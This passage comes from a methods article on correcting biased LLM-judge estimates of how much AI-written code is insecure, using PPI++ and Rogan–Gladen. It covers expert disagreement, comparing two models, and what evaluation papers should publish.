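Only PPI++ improves on ignoring the judge. It is as precise as about 290 expert labels alone, so using the judge saves about 90 labels.

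Rogan–Gladen does badly here because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, even though a random sample of labels can also be used to estimate the insecure rate directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, Rogan–Gladen's variance is never lower than that of prediction-powered inference. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. With 40 to 50 human labels, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbots, the interval around the judge's raw rate never contained the true rate.

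The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled set can contain a different share of vulnerable programs from the benchmark. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in that case. This matters in practice because many validation sets are designed so that half the programs are vulnerable. But Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. That is unlikely if, say, the labelled flaws are mostly SQL injections and those in the benchmark are mostly missing access checks, so it is safer to label a random sample of the benchmark.

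### When expert labels alone are better

The original form of prediction-powered inference helps only if the difference between the judge's and experts' labels varies less from program to program than the experts' labels do. This condition is hard to meet when insecure code is rare. If 5% of programs are insecure, more than four in five of the example judge's flags are false alarms. The original method would then give a margin of error nearly twice as wide as using the expert labels alone, however many programs the judge had labeled. PPI++ would still narrow the margin, but only as much as adding 13% more expert labels would.

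According to *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that a judge no more accurate than the systems it evaluates can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half. For example, it is hard to evaluate a coding model that writes secure programs 95% of the time with a judge that is right 80% of the time.

PPI++ also has to estimate λ from the expert labels, which is unreliable when there are few of them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives when the method beats expert labels alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the judge's scores and the n expert labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. The rule for yes-or-no labels is more complicated, but a sample of 20 programs with only one insecure program gives little information about a judge's sensitivity.

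Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other.

Rogan–Gladen requires a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when it can beat using the same number of expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%. At 90%, the condition holds only if between 17% and 83% of programs are insecure. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

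### What correction cannot repair

All of these methods treat the expert label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume human disagreement is absent or already resolved. When Lunghi and colleagues validated the RiskyPy judge, one expert called 40% of the 50 programs insecure and the other called 66% insecure. The judge called 42% insecure, which is 2 points too high by the first expert's standard and 24 points too low by the second's.

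The judge's error rates also depend on the standard. The last column applies the correction to programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote without guidance, 45.7% of which the judge called insecure:

| Standard | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| first expert | 14 of 20 (70%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 48% |
| second expert | 20 of 33 (61%) | 16 of 17 (94%) | 73% |

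These corrected rates are far too uncertain to use. Having only 50 labelled programs adds a margin of about 27 points to the first rate and 23 points to the second. For the same model's programs after the team's best method was applied, the corrected rate under the first expert's standard is −2%, which is impossible.

It is better to show the gap between the standards than to average it away. With three or more reviewers, a paper can report three rates:

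- lenient: the share of programs that every reviewer calls vulnerable
- panel: the share that a majority calls vulnerable
- strict: the share that at least one reviewer calls vulnerable

For the two RiskyPy experts, the lenient rate is 36% and the strict rate is 70%. With only two experts, there is no panel rate.

The strict rate rises with the number of reviewers, even if their standards are the same. If each reviewer mistakenly flags 5% of safe programs, independently of the others, three reviewers will between them flag 14% of safe programs, and ten will flag 40%. Strict rates from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

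A more careful design defines two thresholds in the rubric and asks every reviewer to judge the code against both. Under the lenient threshold, code could count as vulnerable only if an attacker's input can reach the flaw in the program as written. The strict threshold could also count code that a plausible caller would make exploitable. Reviewers' majority vote then sets a separate label for each threshold, and a "cannot decide" answer can count as vulnerable under the strict threshold and safe under the lenient one.

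Whichever design researchers choose, they have to recalculate the judge's error rates for each standard. If one coding model is safer than another under every standard, the experts' disagreement does not affect that conclusion. Otherwise, researchers should report that the ranking depends on the standard.

### Comparing two models

If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two models' code, it understates the difference between them but still puts them in the right order on average. If its error rates differ, the order can flip. In this invented example, the judge reads 1,000 programs from each model. Model B writes tidy code with reassuring comments, so the judge flags less of it, whether or not it is safe:

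| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure programs | 300 | 360 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Flaws caught | 255 | 252 |
| False alarms | 140 | 64 |
| Raw rate | 39.5% | 31.6% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 30% | 18% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 30% | 36% |

Model B is six points worse than model A, but the judge's scores make it look eight points better. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on model A increases B's apparent lead to 12 points. The models are ranked correctly only when each model's scores are corrected with error rates measured on that model.

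*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which correcting a judge's scores made a wrong ranking worse. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the raw scores from Mistral Large, one of two judges, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

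Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. In the biology example, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning. But the two values can be close even when the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models. In the invented example, J is 0.65 for model A and 0.60 for model B, a difference few people would worry about, because the judge's lower sensitivity on one model is nearly offset by its higher specificity on that model. Papers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, which is also on Fiedler's checklist.

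The best evidence on code is about correctness rather than security. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges decide whether patches from 35 coding agents fixed 250 real software issues, using recorded test results as the reference. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the patches that had failed the tests, depending on which agent wrote them. All three judges tended to accept failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even among patches for the same issue. If security judges behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of the flaws in stronger models' code, and their scores will exaggerate how much safer that code is.

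The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order. Their errors mattered more when two versions of an agent performed similarly. In one comparison, the newer version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower according to the tests, but 9.6 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version increased the average error of such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A validated judge therefore needs new labels whenever a new model is added to the comparison.

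Expert labels are expensive, and 200 per model would be too few to tell whether model A or model B is safer. PPI++ would estimate the six-point gap between them with a margin of about 7.6 points. With 400 labels per model, the margin would be about 5.6 points. Giving both models the same tasks and labelling the same tasks for each usually reduces the margin, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out.

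Adding more judges does not replace expert labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons.

### What to publish

A reader should be able to recalculate the results under a different standard or with a different correction. That requires more than a kappa and a final score:

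- **Rates.** Give the raw and corrected rates under each standard, name the correction method, and state which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.
- **Judge errors.** For each coding model, give the counts of flaws caught, flaws missed, false alarms and safe programs passed. Percentages alone hide how few items they rest on.
- **Individual labels.** Publish each reviewer's label for each item from before any discussion, with an anonymous reviewer code, the short explanation and the reviewer's experience. Lunghi and colleagues include their human labels in the material they released.
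- **Rubric.** Include the full instructions, the threat model and exactly what the reviewers and the judge could see.
- **Sampling.** Explain how the researchers chose the labelled items, and give the weights if some kinds of item were more likely to be chosen.
- **Judge version.** Give the dated model name, the prompt and the settings. For RiskyPy these include `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` at medium reasoning effort, which is much more useful than "GPT-5.1".
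- **Every verdict.** Save the output of each run, including failed ones. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two older small models reversed their preference in 13.6% of repeated comparisons on average. Rerunning the judge later may also be impossible. One of Li's four planned judges stopped returning verdicts with an eighth of the patches still to go.
- **Disputed items.** List the items on which reviewers disagreed, with the reason if they know it: an error, a difference in strictness or a missing fact. If an item exposes an unfixed flaw in real software, the researchers should withhold its details until a fix is available.
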